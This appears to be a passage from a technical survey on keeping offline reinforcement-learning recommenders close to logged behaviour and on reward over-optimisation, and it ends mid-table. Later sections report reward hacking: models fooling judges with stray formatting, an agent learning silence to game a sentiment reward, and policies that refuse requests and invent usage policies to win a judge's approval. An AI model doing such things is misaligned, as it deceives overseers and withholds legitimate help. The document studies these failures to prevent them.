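RAC unsurprisingly earns better rewards than the baselines, which ignore reward entirely. More surprisingly, its reward in Dundee is about what its precision alone would predict. Among the five baselines, the more precise ones also earn better rewards, presumably because drivers themselves avoid long trips and because the favourite station gets a discount. A straight line through their results gives a reward of about −104 at RAC's precision, and RAC scored −114.6. This extrapolation is crude, but the main table doesn't show that the critic improved waits or distances. The ε sweep is better evidence that it did. Comparing RAC with the same network trained only to imitate, and with one trained only on reward, would have shown whether the critic made the difference.

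### Recommenders that learn from clicks and purchases

Online shops have far more data. Xiao and Wang compared five ways of keeping an actor-critic recommender's choices close to the behaviour in its log, using two public datasets, each with about 200,000 browsing sessions. The first dataset covers 26,702 products and the second, from an online retailer, covers 70,852. The table gives the share of held-back clicks where the clicked product was among the top five recommendations.

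| Method | First dataset | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 0.288 | 0.223 |
| Actor-critic, no regulariser | 0.234 | 0.167 |
| Penalty on products rare under the behaviour policy | 0.299 | 0.235 |
| Imitation loss | 0.320 | 0.259 |
| Reverse KL, through weighted cloning | 0.308 | 0.235 |
| Cloned policy in both actor and critic | 0.327 | 0.266 |
| Log-probability under the clone added to the reward | 0.313 | 0.253 |

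Every regularised version beat plain supervised learning, but the unregularised actor-critic did worse. The best version, which penalises departures from past behaviour in both the actor and the critic's target, beat the imitation loss by less than a percentage point. The last two methods optimise the same overall objective and differ only in whether the critic's value includes the penalty for the current action, so the gap between them comes from how the networks learn. Xiao and Wang also found that an adaptive coefficient on the imitation loss beat every fixed coefficient they tried.

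Xin and Arapakis (2021), in *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems*, multiply the two signals instead of adding them. Their actor imitates each logged choice with a weight equal to the critic's advantage for it. To save computation, they estimate the advantage by comparing the logged product with ten drawn at random. Suppose the critic gives a purchased product a value of 5, a clicked one 2, and the random products 1 on average. Averaging each logged product with the ten random ones gives 1.36 for the purchase and 1.09 for the click. Subtracting these averages from the products' own values gives weights of 3.64 and 0.91, so the actor imitates the purchase four times as strongly as the click.

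On the first of the two datasets, this raised the share of purchases in the top five from 0.399 to 0.451 for one standard network, and the share of clicks from 0.288 to 0.329. Weighting by the raw Q-value instead raised the purchase share to 0.439 but slightly lowered the click share. A Q-value also includes everything that happens later in the session, so an unhelpful early click can get a large weight just because a purchase followed.

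Xin and Arapakis train the critic to predict zero reward for the random products, which gives it examples of unchosen products and keeps it from rating everything highly. However, this treats products the shopper never saw as ones the shopper rejected. Even with this training, the critic was a poor recommender by itself. Ranking products by its values put 37.0% of purchases in the top five, compared with 43.7% for the imitation-trained output of the same model.

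### When the reward is agreement with the log

These shopping tests have a weakness that the charging study avoids. Xin and Arapakis reward a recommendation only if the user interacted with that product in the log, and note that this makes the total reward proportional to the hit rate. Reward and fidelity therefore measure nearly the same thing. The tests can show that a critic helps a model predict purchases better than clicks, but not whether it finds something better than what the user chose, because any such recommendation counts as a miss.

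Popular products inflate the scores as well. Xin and Arapakis recalculated a ranking score, weighting each case by the inverse of the product's frequency in the log. For purchases on the first dataset, the score fell from 0.365 to 0.108, so much of the original score came from recommending popular products. They then applied importance weighting to the training, using product frequency to estimate the behaviour policy. This slightly raised the corrected score for clicks and slightly lowered it for purchases, where the weights were noisier because there were fewer examples.

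That correction comes from a YouTube system. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on logs from several earlier recommenders and adapted the correction to lists of several videos. Their method is a policy gradient that, unlike an actor-critic, has no learned critic, and it reweights the logged data instead of using a regulariser to keep the policy close to it. They tested it in live experiments on YouTube as well as in simulations, which few of the studies here did.

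The problem also arises outside reinforcement learning. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* that standard retrieval scores don't always reflect a system's real effect on users or the business.

### Simulated users

A simulator can respond to recommendations that aren't in the log. In *Exploration and Regularization of the Latent Action Space in Recommendation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used simulators to test hyper-actor critic, a design from the video company Kuaishou. Its actor outputs a vector, the "hyper-action", and the system recommends the items whose vectors match it best, so the actor doesn't need a separate output for each of thousands of items. The critic can also score a finished list by averaging the vectors of its items, and a further loss keeps that average close to the hyper-action.

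The supervised loss resembles RAC's, but its data include rejections, which a list of past charges lacks. The loss raises the probability of shown items that the user liked and lowers the probability of shown items that the user ignored.

On short-video data, an actor-critic without the supervised or vector-matching loss reached a simulated reward of 11.4 per session. Supervised learning from the log reached 14.4, and the full hyper-actor critic reached 14.8. On film ratings, the full system beat the best baseline by only about 1%. Removing either loss lowered the reward and made it vary more between users. Strengthening the supervised loss raised the reward up to a point, then lowered it. Liu and colleagues suggest that too much supervision over-exploits the interests a user has already shown.

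The simulated users are networks trained to predict recorded responses. Liu and colleagues trained the policies on a network fitted to the first 80% of the data and scored them on another fitted to all of it. Because most of their data are the same, the two networks probably share many errors, so a policy that exploits an error in the first may also score well on the second. Liu and colleagues warn that real users may be more complex and changeable.

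*An Efficient Continuous Control Perspective for Reinforcement-Learning-based Sequential Recommendation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also replaces the list of items with a continuous action, and regularises both the actor and the critic. The system reproduced logged choices better than its baselines and obtained more long-term reward, but that reward again came from a simulated environment.

### Generative recommenders and the missing critic

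The newest large systems mostly have no critic. A generative recommender gives each item a short code and uses a network similar to a language model, trained to generate the code of the user's next item. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) describes the usual training as supervised learning on logged choices followed by reinforcement learning, most often with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

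GRPO samples several recommendations for the same user, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average score. It divides these differences by their standard deviation and uses the results in place of the critic's advantages. If four sampled stations score −2, −1, −1 and 0, the average is −1 and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) explains that this removes the need for a learned critic and scales better, but that the scores often come from other models and are imperfect measures of what users want. GRPO also learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) reports that this is common, because a mistake in the first part of an item's code sends all the samples to the wrong part of the catalogue.

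*GenRec* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, still uses an imitation loss. It adds the loss to GRPO and compares the result with GRPO alone.

| Training | Hits in top 50 | Reward score, first item | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.719 | 0.103 | 4.96% |
| GRPO | 0.725 | 0.118 | 6.03% |
| GRPO with imitation loss | 0.744 | 0.121 | 2.68% |

This is the clearest evidence in this group that an imitation loss can improve every measure. GRPO alone raised the reward but made the model hallucinate more often. Adding the imitation loss reduced hallucinations to below the rate before GRPO and raised the reward slightly further.

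JD also tested two versions on its homepage, with 10% of traffic each. The supervised model raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%. The version with GRPO and the imitation loss raised them by 9.5% and 8.7%, and JD has since deployed it fully. Most of the gain therefore came from the generative model, and the reward stage added about one percentage point to each figure. *GenRec* reports that each version's improvement is statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the difference between the two versions is significant.

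Another company's live test was less encouraging. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that GRPO with an imitation loss improved some offline reward scores, but a two-week live test found no significant change in the main measures of engagement. The paper attributes the gap to noise in the reward model and proposes applying GRPO only where the reward seems reliable. The live test of this newer method took place in a different week and used a different control, and the paper cautions against comparing the two tests directly.

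*Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) also drops the reward model. It trains the recommender to imitate each logged choice with a weight of $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the rating the user gave. At $\lambda=1$ a five-star choice counts 7.4 times as much as a three-star one, and at $\lambda=0.5$ it counts 55 times as much. This is advantage-weighted cloning for single decisions, where the average value cancels, so no critic is needed. Because the weights are always positive, training never pushes the model away from a logged choice, which can happen with Xin and Arapakis's weights when the critic rates the choice below average.

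On the smaller of two film datasets, the method raised a ranking score from 0.130 for plain imitation to 0.147. Two methods that rely on a learned reward model did far worse than imitation, with PPO, an actor-critic method common in language-model training, scoring 0.030 and DPO, which learns from pairs of options, scoring 0.009. The reward model was inaccurate, with a larger squared error (1.22) than predicting each film's average rating (0.92). The description of PPO includes limits on the size of each update but no penalty for departing from the original model, so PPO's low score doesn't show how a regularised actor-critic would have done.

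Performance was best at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 to 1 on all three public datasets and fell at lower and higher values, much as it did around the best ε in the prescribing study. The gain over weights that rise linearly with the rating was only 2% to 4% on the public datasets, but 106% on Netflix's own data. Chidambaram and colleagues give no absolute scores for the Netflix data, so it is hard to tell why the gain there was so much larger. All these tests are offline, and they count only choices that users later rated highly.

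They also prove that the method can't do much worse than the behaviour policy when ratings are noisy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in average reward is at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of items. They emphasise that the bound grows only slowly with the catalogue. It is still very loose. For 3,706 films, noise of half a star and 95% confidence, it allows a loss of 4.9 stars, which is more than the whole range from one star to five.

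Offline scores can also depend on how many of the top-ranked items a test counts. Many generative recommenders pass from a hundred to more than a thousand candidates to a second system that makes the final choice. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* notes that researchers seldom measure the effect of reinforcement learning on lists this long. As its title indicates, training that improves the top of the list can make the longer list worse.

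*Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Diverse and Novel Recommendations* (Woo, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2025) keeps a critic and uses a language model as the reference policy, to suggest items that the log doesn't cover. The actor is trained to find recommendations that the critic values above the language model's, while the critic is trained to favour the language model's suggestions wherever the data don't contradict them. An extra loss keeps the critic's values for those suggestions close to its values for logged items, to limit extrapolation error.

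On film ratings, the trained system placed the user's next film in its top five 4.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for a standard supervised model and at most 0.6% for the language models alone. Its recommendations also covered more of the catalogue. The reference policy here steers the system away from the user's history and toward unfamiliar films, so the same method that preserves a driver's habits can also be used to broaden what a user watches.

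## Reward errors that the penalty does not stop

Most of the tests on real data scored recommendations with a model of waiting times, survival or taste. Every such model is wrong about some cases, and training raises the measured reward whether or not the true reward also rises. Over-optimisation means raising the measured reward while the outcome it is meant to measure gets worse. Unlike extrapolation error, it can happen even with a perfect critic.

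A KL penalty limits the actor's average departure from the reference policy, which leaves room for a large change in something very rare. Suppose a disused charger has a broken clock, so that the reward overrates it by 10,000, and the cloned policy gives it a probability of $10^{-9}$. Raising that probability to 0.01 costs

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}}\approx 0.161-0.010=0.151$$

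nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The measured average rises by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. One recommendation in a hundred now sends the driver to a dead charger, and the other 99 follow the driver's usual mix. A divergence limit of 0.25 would allow this. A fixed coefficient does even worse, because the penalised optimum puts more than half its probability on the dead charger unless $\alpha$ exceeds about 480. At that strength, the real differences between stations A, B and C have almost no effect.

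### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, the gold score followed

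$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The first curve, for picking the best of $n$ samples, peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-$n$ formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000.

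Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller policy's. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the measured score but not the gold one. The paper warns that this finding could be sensitive to training settings, and later experiments have found more favourable results for the penalty.

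*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, a common source of bias, changed the trade-off but did not remove the over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if the error is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher measured reward also raises the true reward on average. If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half as much as the measured one. The true reward can fall only if the error has a different distribution or is related to the true reward.

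### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the shape of the error distribution. They write the measured reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. The distribution of $U$ is heavy-tailed if $P(U>t)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, so that $e^{ct}P(U>t)$ goes to infinity for every positive $c$.

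Their theorem covers a reference policy whose measured reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target $M$ and any divergence limit $\epsilon$, however small, some policy has an average measured reward above $M$ and a divergence below $\epsilon$. If the true utility is light-tailed, such policies have no higher utility than the reference policy in the limit as the divergence goes to zero. The theorem assumes that each action determines the next state and that only the final state matters for the reward. These assumptions fit text generation well, since each word is added to the text and the reward model scores the finished answer, but they fit driving in traffic less well.

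The proof generalises the broken clock. Choose a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average and costs about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$$

Take a gain of $c=100$ and an error tail that shrinks as $t^{-3}$. The gain requires a KL divergence of 0.22 nats at a threshold of $t=10^4$ and 0.003 nats at $t=10^6$, so aiming for rarer and more extreme errors achieves the same gain with a smaller penalty. With a tail that shrinks as $e^{-t}$, the required divergence is about 100 nats at both thresholds.

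Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises the true utility $V$ without limit if $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, $U$ has a continuous distribution, and $V$ has no upper limit. The penalised optimum's factor $e^{U/\alpha}$ is the product of $e^{V/\alpha}$ and $e^{X/\alpha}$. When the error is independent of the utility, $e^{X/\alpha}$ adds to the divergence but doesn't change how $e^{V/\alpha}$ favours useful actions.

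Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues give an example in which it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. Let $V$ follow a standard bell curve, and let the error be bell-shaped noise when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Nearly all outcomes with an extremely high measured reward are then mediocre ones with a large positive error, and the average utility of these high-reward outcomes is zero.

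Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for heavy tails, using random text and, for one of them, text generated by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text that would get an unusually high score. Giving the best find a 1% probability would have raised the divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only 0.02. So heavy tails probably don't explain the declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that study depended on the true quality. The theorem shows that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but not that training will find one.

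A charging company can reduce this risk by capping the reward. If waits are clipped to between zero and three hours, and the dead charger is then overrated by at most 5, the penalised optimum at $\alpha=1$ chooses it with a probability of about $1.5\times10^{-7}$. But a cap can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that would ignore huge losses. Similarly, a three-hour cap scores a ten-hour wait the same as a three-hour one.

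Capped rewards can still mislead training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies pass-or-fail rewards from an imperfect checker. In its model of training, the outcome depends on the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If this difference is positive, noise slows learning but wrong answers still die out. If it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The same change at zero appeared in an experiment that trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python under artificial noise. The difference can also shift during training if the checker's errors are uneven. For example, a checker might pass 90% of right answers and only 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but pass every wrong answer that uses some formatting trick. Training can then move toward the trick, which can turn the difference negative.

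### Close to the imitator but not to the person

In practice, the reference policy is usually a clone of the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an actor can stay close to the clone without staying close to the person. Behaviour cloning makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{clone})$ small and the penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{actor}\,\|\,\text{clone})$ small, but neither limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{actor}\,\|\,\text{person})$. Suppose a driver never uses a certain station and the clone gives it a probability of 1%. The driver's divergence from the clone is only 0.01, and an actor that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from it, but the actor's divergence from the driver is infinite.

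A careful imitator has to leave such gaps, because it can't rule out actions in situations it has never seen the person face. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with an idealised Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program of $L$ bits gets a prior weight of $2^{-L}$. For any event that has not happened yet, and any program that predicts the person well, there is a slightly longer program that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward as hard as it can. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the longer program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the shorter one. Past data can't separate the two, because they have made the same predictions so far.

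When the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns roughly a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its probability to pursuing the reward. An actor that adopts this behaviour incurs a one-time penalty of about $0.69\Delta$ nats, or 14 nats if the extra instructions take 20 bits. The penalty depends on how briefly one can describe the event, the reward and the target reward level, not on what the person would actually have done.

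More data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Their main concern is a far more capable system that could get near-maximal reward by taking control of how people reward it. A penalty that allows such a system near-maximal reward fails at its main task.

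Cohen and colleagues test part of the argument on a language model. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, plays the student and is also the reference policy. After each student reply, the agent receives a sentiment score from 0 to 1 as its reward. Cohen and colleagues found an ordinary penalty either too weak to restrain the agent or too strong to let it learn, so they built a network whose divergence from the reference policy over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats.

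The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a long exchange of silences reliably earns reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish the pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256-token limit. With 10 nats, it did only part of this.

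GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher was better.

| Comparison | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% |

Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even that few real conversations have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

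This is good evidence that an actor can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out, but weaker evidence for the full theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the best-rewarded policies are simple in general. The flaw in the reward was also easy for a designer to find by reading one conversation.

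### Why the total matters more than the cost per step

A limit of 10 nats over 256 tokens averages only about 0.04 nats per token. The agent could still switch to silence because it used most of the 10 nats on the switch itself and very little on what followed. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations while keeping the total limit the same, the limit per token fell, but silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

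A charging recommender has the same weakness if its reference policy takes recent visits as input. Suppose a clone has learned that drivers usually repeat their last choice, so it gives C a probability of 0.1% after a visit elsewhere and 95% after a visit to C. If the driver follows the advice, the penalty for recommending C is 6.9 nats the first time and 0.05 each time after that. Over 100 charges in a row at C, it totals 12 nats, or 0.12 per charge. With a reference policy that ignores recent visits and always gives C its 5% share, the penalty would be 3.0 nats per charge and 300 in total.

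Under a limit on the average divergence per decision, such as the one in BRAC+, the first of these policies would count as a minor departure even though every recommendation has changed. A designer who uses a sequence model as the reference should therefore limit the total divergence over a month or a year. Giving the model only visits from before the recommender was introduced would also help, because the system then couldn't make its own advice look habitual.

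### An imitator that rules more out

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, a pessimistic imitator taken from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. Suppose two hypotheses remain about a driver, and they give three actions probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.80, 0.20, 0). The imitator uses (0.70, 0.20, 0). These add up to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is the probability that the system asks for help.

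If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. Requests for help also become rarer, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities stays finite however long the system runs.

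Nobody can run this imitator in full, because it has to weigh every computable hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all the models might miss the same possibility. They also concede that the method would limit a system that is useful because it does things no person would do.

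The idea is much more practical for one driver and three stations. If 100 past visits split 70, 25 and 5 between the stations, the lower ends of the 95% ranges for their shares are about 0.60, 0.18 and 0.02. These add up to 0.80, which leaves a probability of 0.20 for asking the driver. This is the opposite of smoothing, and it suits a designer who distrusts the reward.

### Penalties on visited situations

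In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study how much regularisation would make a wrong reward safe to use. They observe that designers choose a reward because it tracks the real goal in ordinary behaviour. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy had.

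Let $\tilde J$ and $J$ be a policy's average proxy and true reward, $\Delta$ the change from the reference policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde J}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between what the two policies visit. The new policy must not visit anything that the reference policy never does. The true reward can't fall as long as the measured gain exceeds the square-root term.

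For the made-up driver, the critic's values have a standard deviation of 0.57 over past visits. Always choosing C gains 1.65, or 2.88 standard deviations, and has a chi-squared divergence of 19. The bound guarantees no loss for this policy if the correlation is at least 0.75. The milder policy, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, gains less, but the bound guarantees no loss if the correlation is at least 0.32.

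The bound also covers the broken clock. Raising a probability from $10^{-9}$ to 0.01 gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, whose square root is 316. An error of 10,000 at a probability of $10^{-9}$ has a standard deviation of 0.316. If this is the reward's only error, the theorem's recommended penalty strength, $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, is also 0.316. The penalty is therefore 0.316 × 316 = 100, which equals the false gain.

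But the designer has to know $r$. Dundee's log of 19,115 charges would almost certainly contain no visit to a charger with a probability of one in a billion, so the reward would look perfect on the log and the recommended penalty would be zero. The theorem gives the penalty strength needed for known kinds of error, but a designer who sets it from data alone has no protection against the rarest ones.

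Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to penalise differences in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its choices. Small changes in choices can add up. Suppose a driver decides each evening by a coin flip whether to charge, and the recommender raises the chance of skipping from 50% to 60%. The divergence is only 0.02 nats per evening, but the chance of skipping ten evenings in a row rises sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%, which makes an empty battery more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee the true reward in general.

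They tested this in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. An unregularised policy blocked the on-ramps, which let cars already on the highway go faster. The proxy for pandemic policy left out political costs, and the one for insulin doses gave money more weight than health. For the chatbot, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, which made all its tomato plants appear watered. The table gives median true rewards; higher is better.

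| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

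(For the chatbot, one answer is the whole task, so the two kinds of penalty are the same apart from the divergence.)

All of these penalties prevented the disasters in the second row, which is the strongest evidence here that regularisation helps against a wrong reward. For insulin, the ordinary penalty on choices did no better than the reference policy, while the penalty on situations recovered most of the possible gain. Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered less. The chatbot's scores differ by 0.13, and the best result on the pandemic task, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on situations. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength by the true reward it achieved, which a designer with only a proxy could not do.

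Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the pessimism further. They train the policy against the worst reward function that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. With the proxy scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, this amounts to maximising

$$r\,\tilde J-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde J^{\,2}}$$

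Setting this above zero gives the same condition as the earlier bound, so a policy that always chooses C still needs a correlation above 0.75. Beyond that point, the two formulas rank policies differently. In experiments on the same five settings, the new method had better worst-case rewards than the earlier one and similar true rewards.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that the earlier method had undertrained a second network, which estimates how often each policy visits each situation. As a result, its policies still entered situations that the reference policy never visits. Longer training reduced these visits. On the pandemic and insulin tasks the network detected none, but they warn that it may have missed rare ones. Their worst-case scores leave out runs that enter such situations, where a wrong reward could do the most harm.

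### What recent experiments with language models found

Whether an ordinary KL penalty reduces reward hacking in current models depends largely on how easy the reward is to exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with either an exact check of the answer or a language model as judge. The table gives the share of test problems solved. "Gradient penalty" is their method, which favours policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly.

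| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Trained with the judge and no KL penalty, the larger model scored far below the 37.5% it had reached before training. In such runs, Ackermann and colleagues saw models add stray brackets and formatting tags that fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented this collapse. The exact check left much less to exploit, and with it the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points.

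Other results fit this pattern. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded a model for avoiding false statements. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers, which contain few errors because they say little. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used a small model's own confidence as the reward, and a coefficient of 0.005 moderately reduced the model's collapse.

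*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that if a checker accepts some wrong answers along with right ones, the penalty pulls the policy back toward the original model's mix of the two. This helps only if the original mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. In one setting where training was already suppressing the wrong answers, raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

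Sometimes no penalty strength works well. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, resumed training a mathematics model from its best checkpoint, just before its scores on new problems began to fall. Penalty coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a coefficient of 1 stopped it by preventing any further improvement. The reward was an exact check, so the model was over-optimising for its training problems rather than exploiting a faulty judge.

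Even a strong judge's score can rise along with the score used in training while the answers become useless. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall, and adding a KL penalty did not improve the results. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well even with the gold standard, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and praising the refusal. One such policy, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, beat the baseline answers about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing test with a different judge.

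*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. Its method holds back only the updates for which the reward model seems unreliable, and it reached a higher peak true reward than the KL penalty did at any coefficient tested.

The remaining option is to repair the reward while training continues. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model regularly reads the policy's answers and writes penalties for recurring faults that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every new answer. On counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside tests, whereas the corrected reward allowed longer training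 and better results. A charging company could do something similar by having someone check the recommendations with the highest rewards each week, and the charger with the broken clock would be at the top of the list.

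## When the record is poor or changes over time

A preference regulariser can do harm even when the reward is right, because the behaviour it preserves may be bad. Suppose the made-up driver goes to station A only out of ignorance, and the critic's values of −2, −1 and 0 for stations A, B and C include everything that matters. At a penalty coefficient of $\alpha=4$, the actor still recommends A 63% of the time. Its expected value is −1.56, only slightly better than the −1.65 from the driver's own habits. More training won't help, because this policy already maximises the combined objective.

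Hu and colleagues tested how much the quality of the reference policy matters. They cloned three policies from each of four D4RL hopper and walker datasets, one each from the best, middle and worst 5% of runs. They then trained TD3+BC with the actor pulled toward one of these clones instead of toward the logged actions. The actor ended up at least about as good as its clone, and often better. But actors pulled toward the best clone beat those pulled toward the worst on all four datasets.

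Cloning only the highest-reward runs makes sense for a robot if the reward covers the whole task, but not for a person if the reward leaves out their tastes.

### Moving the reference policy

Hu and colleagues' remedy, iteratively refined behaviour regularisation, resets the reference policy to the latest actor after each round. If the critic's values stay fixed and each round reaches its optimum, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{Q/\alpha}$ again. After $t$ rounds the policy is

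$$\pi_t(a)\;\propto\;\beta(a)\,e^{tQ(a)/\alpha}$$

The table follows the made-up driver through four rounds at $\alpha=1$.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Expected value | KL from previous policy | KL from original record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.65 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | −1.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
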